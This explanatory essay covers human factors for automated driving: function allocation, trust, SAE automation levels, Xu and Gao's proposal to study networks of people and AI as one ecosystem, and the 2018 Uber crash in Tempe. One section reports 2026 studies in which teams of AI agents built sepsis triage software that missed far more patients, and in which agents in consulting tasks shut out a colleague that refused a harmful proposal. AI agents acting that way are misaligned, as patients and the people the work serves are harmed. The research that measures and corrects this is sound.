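# Human-AI joint cognitive ecosystems: human factors for networks of people, automated vehicles and traffic systems

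## How human factors studies one person and one machine

Human factors, which here includes ergonomics and engineering psychology, is the study and design of systems to fit human abilities and limits. The field grew out of military work in the 1940s on aircraft, displays and control rooms, and it has usually studied one person working with one machine. City traffic no longer fits that picture well. Drivers now share the streets with signals that respond to sensors and with driverless taxis that get advice from staff in distant control rooms. Since about 2022, a group of researchers based in China has argued for studying all of these people and machines as one "joint cognitive ecosystem", a network of many human-machine pairs. Most of the ideas in that proposal come from studying single pairs.

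A driver on a motorway may use a car that steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. The driver barely needs to steer or use the pedals, but must watch the road and take over at once when the car makes a mistake.

### Who does what

Someone had to decide which parts of driving this car would do and which the driver would keep. Human factors researchers call that decision function allocation. The classic treatment is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report Fitts wrote with nine other psychologists. It lists six things people do better than machines: detect faint light or sound, perceive patterns, improvise, recall relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reason inductively, and exercise judgement. It lists five that machines do better: respond fast with smooth and powerful force, do routine work,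 store information briefly and then erase it, reason deductively (including computing), and do many things at once.

Under this list, the car handles steady lane-keeping and the driver handles unusual events, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic across. The psychologists cautioned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. Their caution was wise, because every driverless car now has to perceive patterns, a task they gave to people.

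Fitts and his co-authors were more worried about monitoring, another part of the driver's job. One of the four designs they considered for air traffic control was an automatic system with a human monitor, and they thought it often would not work well. People who are inactive for long stretches become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Even an alert monitor cannot decide well in an emergency without knowing what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before. They therefore proposed, as a working principle, that machines should monitor people. They pointed to the railways, which had long relied on staff to move traffic and mainly on automatic equipment to watch for collisions. They also listed the claim that people monitor poorly among the hypotheses that still needed testing, and the chairman of the sponsoring committee warned in the foreword that not everyone would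 accept it.

Many modern cars contain both arrangements. With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the machine checks, braking briefly when a crash is close. When lane-keeping and distance-keeping are engaged together, the person checks the machine's driving.

The list has had critics for decades. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that designers who describe people in the same terms as machines will end up designing the people out. Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 to the assumption that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. When designers automate a task, they change the work that remains, often in ways they did not expect. Defenders reply that engineers can at least use the list to decide whether to automate a given task, while talk of partnership between person and machine usually doesn't help them decide. The critics seem to be right about the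 motorway driver, because a driver who no longer steers becomes a spectator, with a spectator's habits of attention.

### The pair as one unit

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 gave this objection a wider audience, because existing theories of safety could not explain how trained operators had become so confused about the state of their own plant. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods responded with an approach they called cognitive systems engineering. In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, a reprint of their 1983 paper), Hollnagel and Woods wrote that older research on people and machines had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. They wanted to study thinking in the whole working unit, which they called a joint cognitive system. It consists of people and machines that do cognitive work together, and the researcher treats them as one thing. They expanded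 the idea into a book in 2005.

Some invented numbers show why the choice of unit matters. Suppose the car alone detects 95 percent of stopped vehicles, and an attentive driver alone detects 99 percent. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. Now suppose the driver has come to rely on the car and catches only half of what it misses. The pair then misses 0.05 × 0.5, or one in 40, compared with one in 100 for the attentive driver alone. Testing the car and an attentive driver separately would not reveal this.

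A joint cognitive system can include more than one person, and researchers in this tradition have long studied control rooms and hospital wards. Researchers who work on cars, though, usually study one driver and one vehicle. Xu and Gao (2024), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, treat the two as "cognitive agents", meaning that each perceives a situation and acts on it. They drive together, with the human as leader and final authority. The framework is conceptual, and Xu and Gao say it needs further work to support and validate it.

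### Knowing what is going on

Xu and Gao base their account of how each agent processes information on the theory of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. Endsley distinguished three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. Our driver sees a lorry ahead (perception), realises that it is standing still and that the car has not begun to slow (understanding), and expects a collision within seconds (anticipation). A driver can fail at any level. For example, a driver who sees the lorry but wrongly assumes that the car has detected it has failed at understanding.

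At 90 km/h a car covers 25 metres a second and needs about 45 metres to stop under hard braking (7 m/s²). If the lorry is 100 metres away, the driver has to start braking within 2.2 seconds. Fitts and his co-authors cited a 1947 experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see either the ground or the instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.35 seconds on average to begin moving the controls when they could see the ground, and 1.55 seconds when they had only instruments. Driving differs from flying, and a driver already watching the road would be quicker, but one who looked up from a phone and needed as long as those pilots would have less than a second to spare.

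Engineers describe manual driving as a control loop in which the driver sees the road, turns the wheel, feels and sees the result, and corrects. Each correction updates the driver's picture of the situation. When the assistance is on, the car runs this loop by itself, and the driver can lose track of the situation without noticing. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem. The supervising driver is slow to notice a failure and work out what has failed, and may be out of practice at the task that now needs doing. The 1951 report had already warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose some of their skill in manual flying.

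### Trust that matches the machine

How closely the driver watches depends a good deal on trust. The standard account, John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability in the task at hand. Overtrust, which is trust beyond what the machine can do, leads people to rely on it where it fails, while too little trust, or distrust, leads them to switch off a machine that would have helped.

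High trust is therefore not a fault in itself. A driver may be right to trust lane-keeping almost completely on a dry motorway with fresh markings, but the same trust becomes overtrust where roadworks begin. Lee and See ask how precisely trust follows changes in a machine's ability, and whether people trust particular functions at particular moments or the machine as a whole.

The more reliable a machine is, the fewer failures its user sees to learn from. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A driver whose car has handled 300 stopped vehicles without a miss can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 100, and only in similar conditions. The record probably feels like much stronger evidence than it is.

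### Levels of automation

The motorway car fits into the classification that regulators and manufacturers generally use, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE is an association of engineers that publishes technical standards. The taxonomy's six levels depend on how duties are divided between the person and the system while the system is on.

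| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2: partial | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Person, when the system issues a request or a fault is evident |
| 4: high | System | System | System |
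| 5: full | System | System | System |

Levels 1 to 4 apply only in the conditions the maker designed the system for, such as motorways in fair weather. A Level 5 system would have to drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

The running example is Level 2. SAE's chart for the public, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), states the driver's duty: "You must constantly supervise these support features". The levels describe duties, which people do not always perform. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver, but is neglecting that duty. SAE International mentions monitoring the user as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance from complacency, and considers it useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3.

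Xu and Gao call the scheme technology-centred because it splits the task between driver and car and leaves out how the two might cooperate. That is true, but SAE set out to describe roles, not to offer a method for designing them. Xu and Gao also write that vehicles up to Level 4 still need human drivers to take part in driving. Under SAE's definition, however, a Level 4 vehicle needs no supervisor within its operating conditions, and anyone on board is a passenger. This matters for robotaxis, which have no human driver on board and get help from people elsewhere.

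They usually help through remote assistance, in which a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. SAE gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object in its lane. An assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle does all the driving throughout. If the person steers or brakes in real time, SAE calls that remote driving. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the state aligned its definitions of the two roles with SAE's after companies complained of a mismatch. A remote assistant is worse off than the motorway driver in one respect. The assistant joins after the trouble has begun, and so may lack the knowledge of what had just happened that Fitts and his co-authors thought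 a person needed for a sound decision.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The driver has to bring this about at Levels 1 and 2, while the system can do so alone at Levels 4 and 5. The vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder or at a depot, but SAE also allows it to stop in its current path of travel.

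Regulators are now considering where the vehicle stops. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a comment on a draft two months earlier, SAE pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached the draft's "mitigated risk condition" in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

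### A second car, a pedestrian and a signal

The driver now leaves the motorway and approaches a crossing in town, followed by a driverless car. A pedestrian stands at the kerb, and a traffic signal uses sensors to time its phases. With the driver and the assisted car, that makes five agents. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise links, because each agent can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. The driver and the assisted car have one link, the five agents have 10, a junction with 20 agents has 190, and one with 40 has 780.

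The formula gives an upper limit, since many links are idle at any moment. The pedestrian may never notice the second car, for example. But indirect links can matter too. If the pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes hard, the second car has to brake as well, even though its sensors may not have detected the pedestrian.

How hard a driver can safely brake depends on how quickly the car behind responds. Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, and can brake equally hard. If the second car starts braking t seconds after the first, it travels an extra 14 × t metres and needs at least that much gap to avoid a collision. That is 7 metres for a delay of half a second and 14 metres for a full second. If the gap is 10 metres, full braking is safe with the shorter delay but causes a rear-end crash with the longer one, and the driver in front cannot tell which delay it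 will be.

The pedestrian has a similar problem. Walking is best if the driver yields and waiting is best if the driver goes on, while the driver's best choice depends in the same way on the pedestrian. They collide if both go and waste time if both wait. On the empty motorway, the result of the driver's action a depended only on that action and the road, so one could write it as U(a). At the crossing it is U(a₁, a₂, …, a₅), and the best choice of a₁ changes with the other four. The right length for the signal's green phase also depends on who arrives and how quickly they clear the junction.

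Human factors researchers have known about such dependence for a long time. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that aircraft moving independently towards one runway would be likely to collide, so control had to make each aircraft's movements depend on those of the others. However, their list of abilities compares people with machines, so it doesn't help in deciding which of two machines should give way. The driver at the crossing must now also judge whether to trust a machine they neither own nor operate, and experimenters have only recently begun to test this kind of trust.

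The 1951 report did contain a rule for conflicts between people. Other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. Pilots know their own fuel and icing, and controllers know the traffic over a wide area. At the crossing, the driver can see the pedestrian's face, the signal has a count of the waiting cars, and a remote assistant may know that the second car has a fault, but none of them is best informed about the whole situation.

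## The proposal to study networks of people and AI systems as one ecosystem

In 2022 Wei Xu, a human factors researcher at Zhejiang University, proposed studying a scene like this crossing as a single system. Xu has restated the idea several times since, mostly with Zaifeng Gao, a psychologist at the same university. Xu, Gao and Ge (2022) set it out in detail in *New paradigmatic orientations and research agenda of human factors science*, extending the joint cognitive system from one driver and car to a whole ecosystem. Their main examples are smart cities and intelligent transport. They argue that the safety of any one car depends partly on how it interacts with everything around it, so researchers who study cars one at a time will miss some of the danger.

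### Three scales

Xu, Gao and Ge compare their three-scale scheme to the way behavioural scientists study individuals, groups and societies. The smallest scale is one person working with one AI system, and the middle scale is the ecosystem of many such pairs. The largest, which they call an intelligent sociotechnical system, adds laws, organisations, ethics and public opinion. Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, picture the same three scales as a point, a plane and a cube.

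At the crossing, a researcher studying only the driver and the car would ask whether the driver notices that the car has failed to detect the pedestrian. A researcher studying the ecosystem would also ask whether the driverless car behind can stop in time, and whether the signal should have held the traffic back. Questions about society include who pays for a crash, and whether people should agree in advance that cars protect pedestrians before passengers.

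The scales overlap. Traffic rules, for instance, appear in both the ecosystem and the society around it. Xu (2026) now uses four levels in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, placing the organisation between the single pair and the ecosystem. This suits robotaxis better, because a company decides how many remote assistants to employ and what they may do.

### Four features of an ecosystem

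The English versions of the proposal describe four features of the ecosystem: system-wide design, human authority, distributed coordination and joint learning. The 2022 text has a fifth feature, combining what people and machines each do best, which the later versions spread across the other four.

System-wide design means improving the network as a whole, even where that differs from improving each pair. Suppose a carmaker wants fewer false stops and sets its cars to brake only when an obstacle is almost certain. The cars then brake later and harder. Passengers get a smoother ride on most days, but the drivers behind must cope with sudden stops. A test of one car on an empty track would show the smoother ride but not the effect on other drivers.

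Human authority means that people keep the final decision throughout the network. Xu and colleagues treat this as a principle of human-centred AI, the wider programme that includes the proposal, whose supporters want AI to extend people's abilities and leave people in charge. The principle is easy to apply to one driver in one car, but the crossing also involves a pedestrian, a remote assistant and perhaps a passenger in the driverless car, and these people may want different things. Xu, Gao and Ge want the system to allocate authority and responsibility in real time, but they give no procedure for this and do not rank the people involved.

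Coordination is distributed because nobody at the crossing knows everything. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, proposes that people and machines share situation awareness and decisions across the network. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, add that each human-AI pair should stay fairly independent while the network shares information, reconciles goals and moves resources where they are useful.

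Joint learning is the feature that draws most on biology. Xu and colleagues expect people and machines to adapt to one another, transfer knowledge between tasks and organise themselves as conditions change. They present this as a strength, but it could also cause problems. For example, a traffic signal might learn to give longer green phases to cars that arrive in groups, and the cars might then learn to bunch up to get them. Each would have adapted successfully to the other, but pedestrians would wait longer. A safety test that engineers ran on the signal before the cars adapted would also be out of date.

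### The driving example

Xu, Gao and Ge apply the idea to a driver who shares the driving with an automated car. They build the ecosystem in three layers, each containing the one before.

| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Driver and car | The driver, sensors that watch the road and the driver, the car's controls and its on-board software agents |
| Connected roads and other road users | The network that links vehicles, sensors in the road, pedestrians, other automated cars, smart road signals |
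| Traffic control | Smart traffic signals, smart traffic rules, the city's traffic command centre |

In the first layer, the assisted car might detect that its driver is looking at a phone and sound a warning. In the second, it could send an alert to the driverless car behind it before braking. If the alert lets the second car brake half a second sooner at 50 km/h, that car stops 7 metres shorter, which would have prevented the rear-end crash in the earlier example. In the third, the command centre could hold the signal at red or reroute traffic.

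The second layer includes pedestrians and other automated cars but not cyclists or ordinary cars. The list is open-ended, so this may be an oversight, but these road users are the hardest to include. A cyclist cannot receive a message from a car's computer, and the driver of an old car can reply only with lights, horn and gestures. As long as cyclists and ordinary cars share the road with automated ones, much of the coordination will have to work without a data link.

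Xu, Gao and Ge conclude that design limited to individual cars cannot guarantee the safety of the whole system. That is surely right, although designing the system as a whole could not guarantee it either. They describe three ways to build the system: start with the cars and work up to the command centre, start with the command centre and work down, or do both at once. They think doing both may be safest, but offer no evidence for this.

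### Remote operators as a backup

Part of the example covers a car that has gone out of control because of a fault, a hacker or a driver who has lost consciousness. Xu, Gao and Ge want the car's own emergency system to act first and protect everyone nearby. As a backup, an operator at the traffic command centre or in the company's control room would take over the car remotely and direct other automated cars around it. They mention remote driving over a 5G mobile network as one way to do this.

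In SAE's terms this is remote driving, which requires more of the operator than the remote assistance that robotaxis usually get. It also requires a working data link, which a hacker or fault that disables the car's controls may disable too. The operator might need ten seconds to understand the scene, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. A remote operator is therefore most useful once the car has stopped itself.

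Xu, Gao and Ge write that designers must respect human limits and give the operators good situation awareness. They do not estimate how many operators a city would need, and a hypothetical example shows why the answer is not obvious. If a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes three minutes, the control room gets 100 requests an hour. That keeps 100 × 3/60 = 5 operators busy on average. A staff of 20 is four times that average, but if a single event strands 300 cars at once, the operators need 15 rounds of three minutes each, and the last cars wait 42 minutes for help to begin.

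In a common-cause failure, one fault or event disables many units at once. A backup sized for separate failures can be far too small when many units fail together, as happened in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025.

### Trust and conflict between systems

Xu, Gao and Dainoff also propose that trust should extend across systems and hold between people, between people and machines, and between machines. Gao and colleagues suggest that a machine could keep an estimate of how far to trust a person, based on the person's state, habits and performance. A machine could presumably do the same for another machine.

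Calibrating that kind of trust is hard. Suppose the driverless car gets a warning from a stranger's car that a pedestrian has stepped out, and a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. If p is the probability that the warning is true, braking is better when 99p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1 percent. The car should therefore brake even when the warning is probably false. Other cars would follow the same rule, so one faulty or hacked transmitter could stop a whole street even if each car's level of trust suited its own decision.

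Xu and colleagues also call for mechanisms to resolve conflicts between AI systems from different companies, which may be built to different ethical standards or for different cultures. They suggest technical standards and traffic rules as remedies. It would help to separate conflicts over facts from conflicts over priority. If two cars classify an object in the lane differently, and only one identifies it as an empty bag, sharing their sensor data may settle the conflict. If their data agree but both cars plan to go first, more data will not help, so someone has to set a rule in advance or decide on the spot. Xu and colleagues do not propose such a rule.

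### How new the idea is

In their 2022 text, Xu and colleagues claimed to be the first internationally to extend the human-AI pair to an ecosystem, though older research makes this claim look too strong. They wrote that research on systems with many AI agents was mainly engineering, and that they had seen no human factors work on how to design and build such systems.

In the 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a team on a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and passed the bearings to the bridge by telephone. There, one team member wrote the bearings down, and another drew them as lines on a chart to see where they crossed. No single sailor worked out the position. Hutchins called this distributed cognition and studied the whole team, with its instruments and charts, as one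 thinking system.

Neville Stanton and colleagues took a similar view of situation awareness in 2006. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, people and machines each hold part of the information about a situation. These parts must be compatible but can differ, because different agents have different jobs. At the crossing, the signal needs a count of the waiting cars, while the pedestrian needs to know whether the nearest car is slowing down. In 2014 Paul Salmon, Stanton and others applied this idea to real roads in a study of how drivers, cyclists and motorcyclists understood the same route differently.

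The theory of joint cognitive systems also allowed for networks from early on. Hollnagel and Woods let the analyst draw the boundary of the system to suit the question. A driver and a car can form one joint cognitive system within a larger one that includes the road and the traffic controllers. On this reading, the ecosystem is a large joint cognitive system with smaller ones nested inside it. Safety researchers already had methods for tracing an accident through a whole organisation.

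Xu and colleagues openly draw on some of this work and cite Hollnagel and Woods as a foundation. *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science* (Xu, Gao and Ge, 2024), in the version published in *Acta Psychologica Sinica*, lists distributed situation awareness among the ecosystem's own methods. In 2026, Xu called ecosystems "distributed cognitive systems". The later English texts also make the milder claim that research on many AI systems has paid little attention to how people and AI work together.

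The best reply to the charge that the proposal is unoriginal is that the machines have changed. The charts and instruments Hutchins described held information, but they did not learn, choose a course or initiate actions. Xu's table comparing older machines with AI systems lists learning, unpredictable output and the ability to initiate actions as new. An ecosystem may contain many such machines, made by companies that do not consult one another, and all of them may keep changing after they go into service. The older theories were developed around teams that had a common employer and used equipment that stayed the same from day to day.

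This reply is persuasive, but the table overstates the contrast. It describes older machines, such as washing machines, lifts and production lines, as waiting for human instructions. But many machines without AI act without such instructions, including thermostats, circuit breakers and the simpler kinds of automatic emergency braking. Stanton and colleagues also counted machines as agents. It is probably fairest to say that studying the whole network is an old idea, but that much less is known about networks in which several machines learn at the same time and are controlled by different owners.

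### What is missing

The proposal so far lacks a measure of how well an ecosystem performs, a formal model of how its parts interact, and experiments. In 2022, Xu and colleagues listed a way to evaluate performance as a task for future research, and noted that the experimental methods of human factors had been developed around single human-machine systems. Xu wrote in 2026 that the area "is still in its early stages" and that developing theories and methods was critical. Gao and colleagues report gaps in the tools for modelling such systems and the platforms for testing them. They also say that their existing methods suit fairly closed settings but work poorly for emergencies and conflicting goals in open ones.

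The most developed application is the driving case study by Xu, Gao and Dainoff. They reviewed the literature, interviewed industry experts and held working sessions with them, then listed what current designs lack on each of the three scales. At the ecosystem scale, they found that designers concentrate on the single driver and car and neglect pedestrians, roads and other vehicles. However, they derived their own design requirements from the gaps at the scale of the single driver and car. These requirements include monitoring the driver's state and letting the driver accept, reject or override the car's suggestions. They describe the findings as preliminary and are still validating them with other experts.

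The team's experiments have the same limit. Gao and colleagues say that their applied studies have tested their frameworks. In one of these studies, an experiment on trust in automated cars, drivers adjusted their trust better when the car showed them what it perceived and what it expected to happen. This is useful evidence about one driver and one car, but for the ecosystem the team offers a plan to link cars with each other, with the road and with remote computers.

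A simple formula shows what a test would have to measure. Let hᵢ be the harm that pair i causes when researchers test it alone, and hᵢⱼ the extra harm, or the saving, that comes from pairs i and j meeting. Ignoring effects that need three or more pairs, the total is

H = Σ hᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over every two pairs. Researchers who test 20 pairs separately learn 20 values of hᵢ and nothing about the 190 values of hᵢⱼ. If the second sum is close to zero, the single-pair approach is good enough. Xu and colleagues are in effect betting that it is large, and they have not yet measured it.

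### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Researchers outside transport have measured something close to it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to one AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model, to see whether the team behaved as safely as its members did alone. They used five Anthropic models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

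In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could achieve both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half the cases.

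In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents. The team's software caught far fewer cases than the single agent's when the agents ran on the three most capable models. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the strongest model, meaning the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

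The ranking was different on a second task, in which the agents built a system to recommend news articles and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The team on Mythos Preview did only 3 points worse than the single agent, the smallest gap among the five models, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. An operator could not have predicted how a team of agents would behave on one task from the model's ability or its result on another task.

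Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others might deal with it. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage fell from an average of 24 points to about 4 once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. This kind of statistical analysis also cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

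The researchers then tried to fix the teams' safety problems. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not work. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy combined two measures. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the task, and one coder served as safety lead, with the job of making the whole system safe and the power to change any colleague's work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level with every model. On the news task, it brought them within a few points of that level, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. Each measure alone gave uneven results.

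In an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of gap in a wider set of tests. They compared teams with single agents on these two problems and on ten business-consulting tasks. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In some consulting runs, one agent refused to take part in a harmful proposal, and the others stopped emailing that agent and carried on. Shen and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, but they do not claim that every model shows the gap.

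These results support the central claim of Xu and colleagues, that combining safe parts can produce a less safe whole. They give less support to the hope that sharing information will produce coordination, since a shared chat had much less effect than giving one agent the duty and the power to act. City traffic differs from these teams in important ways. The agents in the experiments ran on one model, had no people among them and worked towards a common goal, while road users have their own goals.

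The remedy would also be hard to apply to road traffic. The manager could appoint a safety lead because all the agents worked on one project. A carmaker's safety lead cannot rewrite a rival's software or change the timing of traffic signals. A traffic command centre comes closest to the role, but Xu and colleagues have not said what powers it would have over cars it does not own.

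## The 2018 Uber test-car crash, analysed as one pair and as a system

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Xu and colleagues claim that studying one person with one machine misses part of the danger, and this crash is a good test of that claim because researchers have analysed it both as one pair and as a system. Uber had changed the relevant parts of the software by the end of that year. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents.

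### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 with one operator in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. About six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show.

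| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
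| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |

The operator looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

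The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed. The software needed at least two positions to work out an object's direction, so after each change it treated Herzberg as a new object with no known direction. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along it.

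Uber deliberately programmed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

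A rough calculation shows how these settings combined. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. With the hardest braking the road surface allowed, it could have stopped in about 21 metres, so it might just have missed her. But if Uber had removed only the delay and kept the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at 50 km/h or more. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at around 36 km/h.

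### One operator and one machine

The software left emergencies to an operator who was relying on it to drive. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

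The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor both the road and the software. It described her distraction by a television show as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to follow when a machine seldom fails. Like the supervisor in the motorway example, she trusted the automation too much and was out of the loop.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres from Herzberg, on a road with adequate street lighting. The NTSB calculated that the operator then had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully. That estimate looks cautious, because it seems to subtract the car's stopping time from the time left before impact, although a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The car needed about 22 metres to stop from the speed it was travelling, which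 leaves 52 metres, or roughly 2.6 seconds, to start braking.

This analysis leads to useful remedies. For example, the car could have sounded its alarm earlier, and Uber later installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds. But the analysis does not explain why the operator was alone, or why the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking was not used.

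### Two braking systems and no rule between them

Volvo had equipped the car to detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake by itself, but these functions switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies told NTSB this was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems.

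The second reason is the kind of conflict between machines that interests Xu and colleagues. Nobody had decided which system should take priority, so the engineers switched Volvo's off. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car slowed enough for her to get clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

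When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its own system and Volvo's were both active. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should take priority. An analyst who looked only at the operator and Uber's software could easily have missed this remedy, because it involved Volvo's system too.

### AcciMap: charting causes by level

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap in 1997 as a chart of an accident's causes, with government at the top and the physical scene at the bottom. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) applied AcciMap and seven other methods to the Tempe crash to find one that a British road-accident investigation body could use. Stanton and Salmon had also worked on distributed situation awareness, so they already supported the systems view.

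The analyst first lists everyone who shares responsibility for safety and places each at a level. Stanton and colleagues found 19 such actors on eight levels. The analyst then records what each actor did, or failed to do, that contributed to the crash. The team identified 39 such decisions, actions and events. The analyst draws arrows to show which ones influenced others, then looks for remedies at every level. The team proposed 21 remedies. The table groups some of their levels and adds details from the NTSB investigation.

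| Level | Contribution to the crash | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| International and national bodies | Lack of technical standards for automated cars and their testing | New standards, for example requiring two testers in each car |
| Government and regulators | Arizona required no permit | Laws and permits, with enforcement |
| Uber's management | Poor assessment of risk | Study the operator's tasks and workload, and the human and technical risks |
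| City planners | A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path | Fence off such places and improve lighting |
| Technical and operational managers | One operator per car; Volvo's braking switched off | Two operators with dual controls; leave safety systems on |
| People on the road | Operator distracted; pedestrian impaired by drugs and crossing away from a crosswalk | One operator watches the road at all times |
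| Equipment | Phone within reach | Phones in the glovebox |

The links between the parts of the system matter more than the parts themselves. Uber had first planned to test in California, but the state revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits, and the governor of Arizona encouraged the company to test there instead. From 1 March 2018, Arizona asked companies for a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside, but not if an operator was on board. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. If two people each look away 34 percent of the time, independently of each other, both look away at once only about 12 percent of the time. A second crew member would probably also have discouraged the operator from watching the television show.

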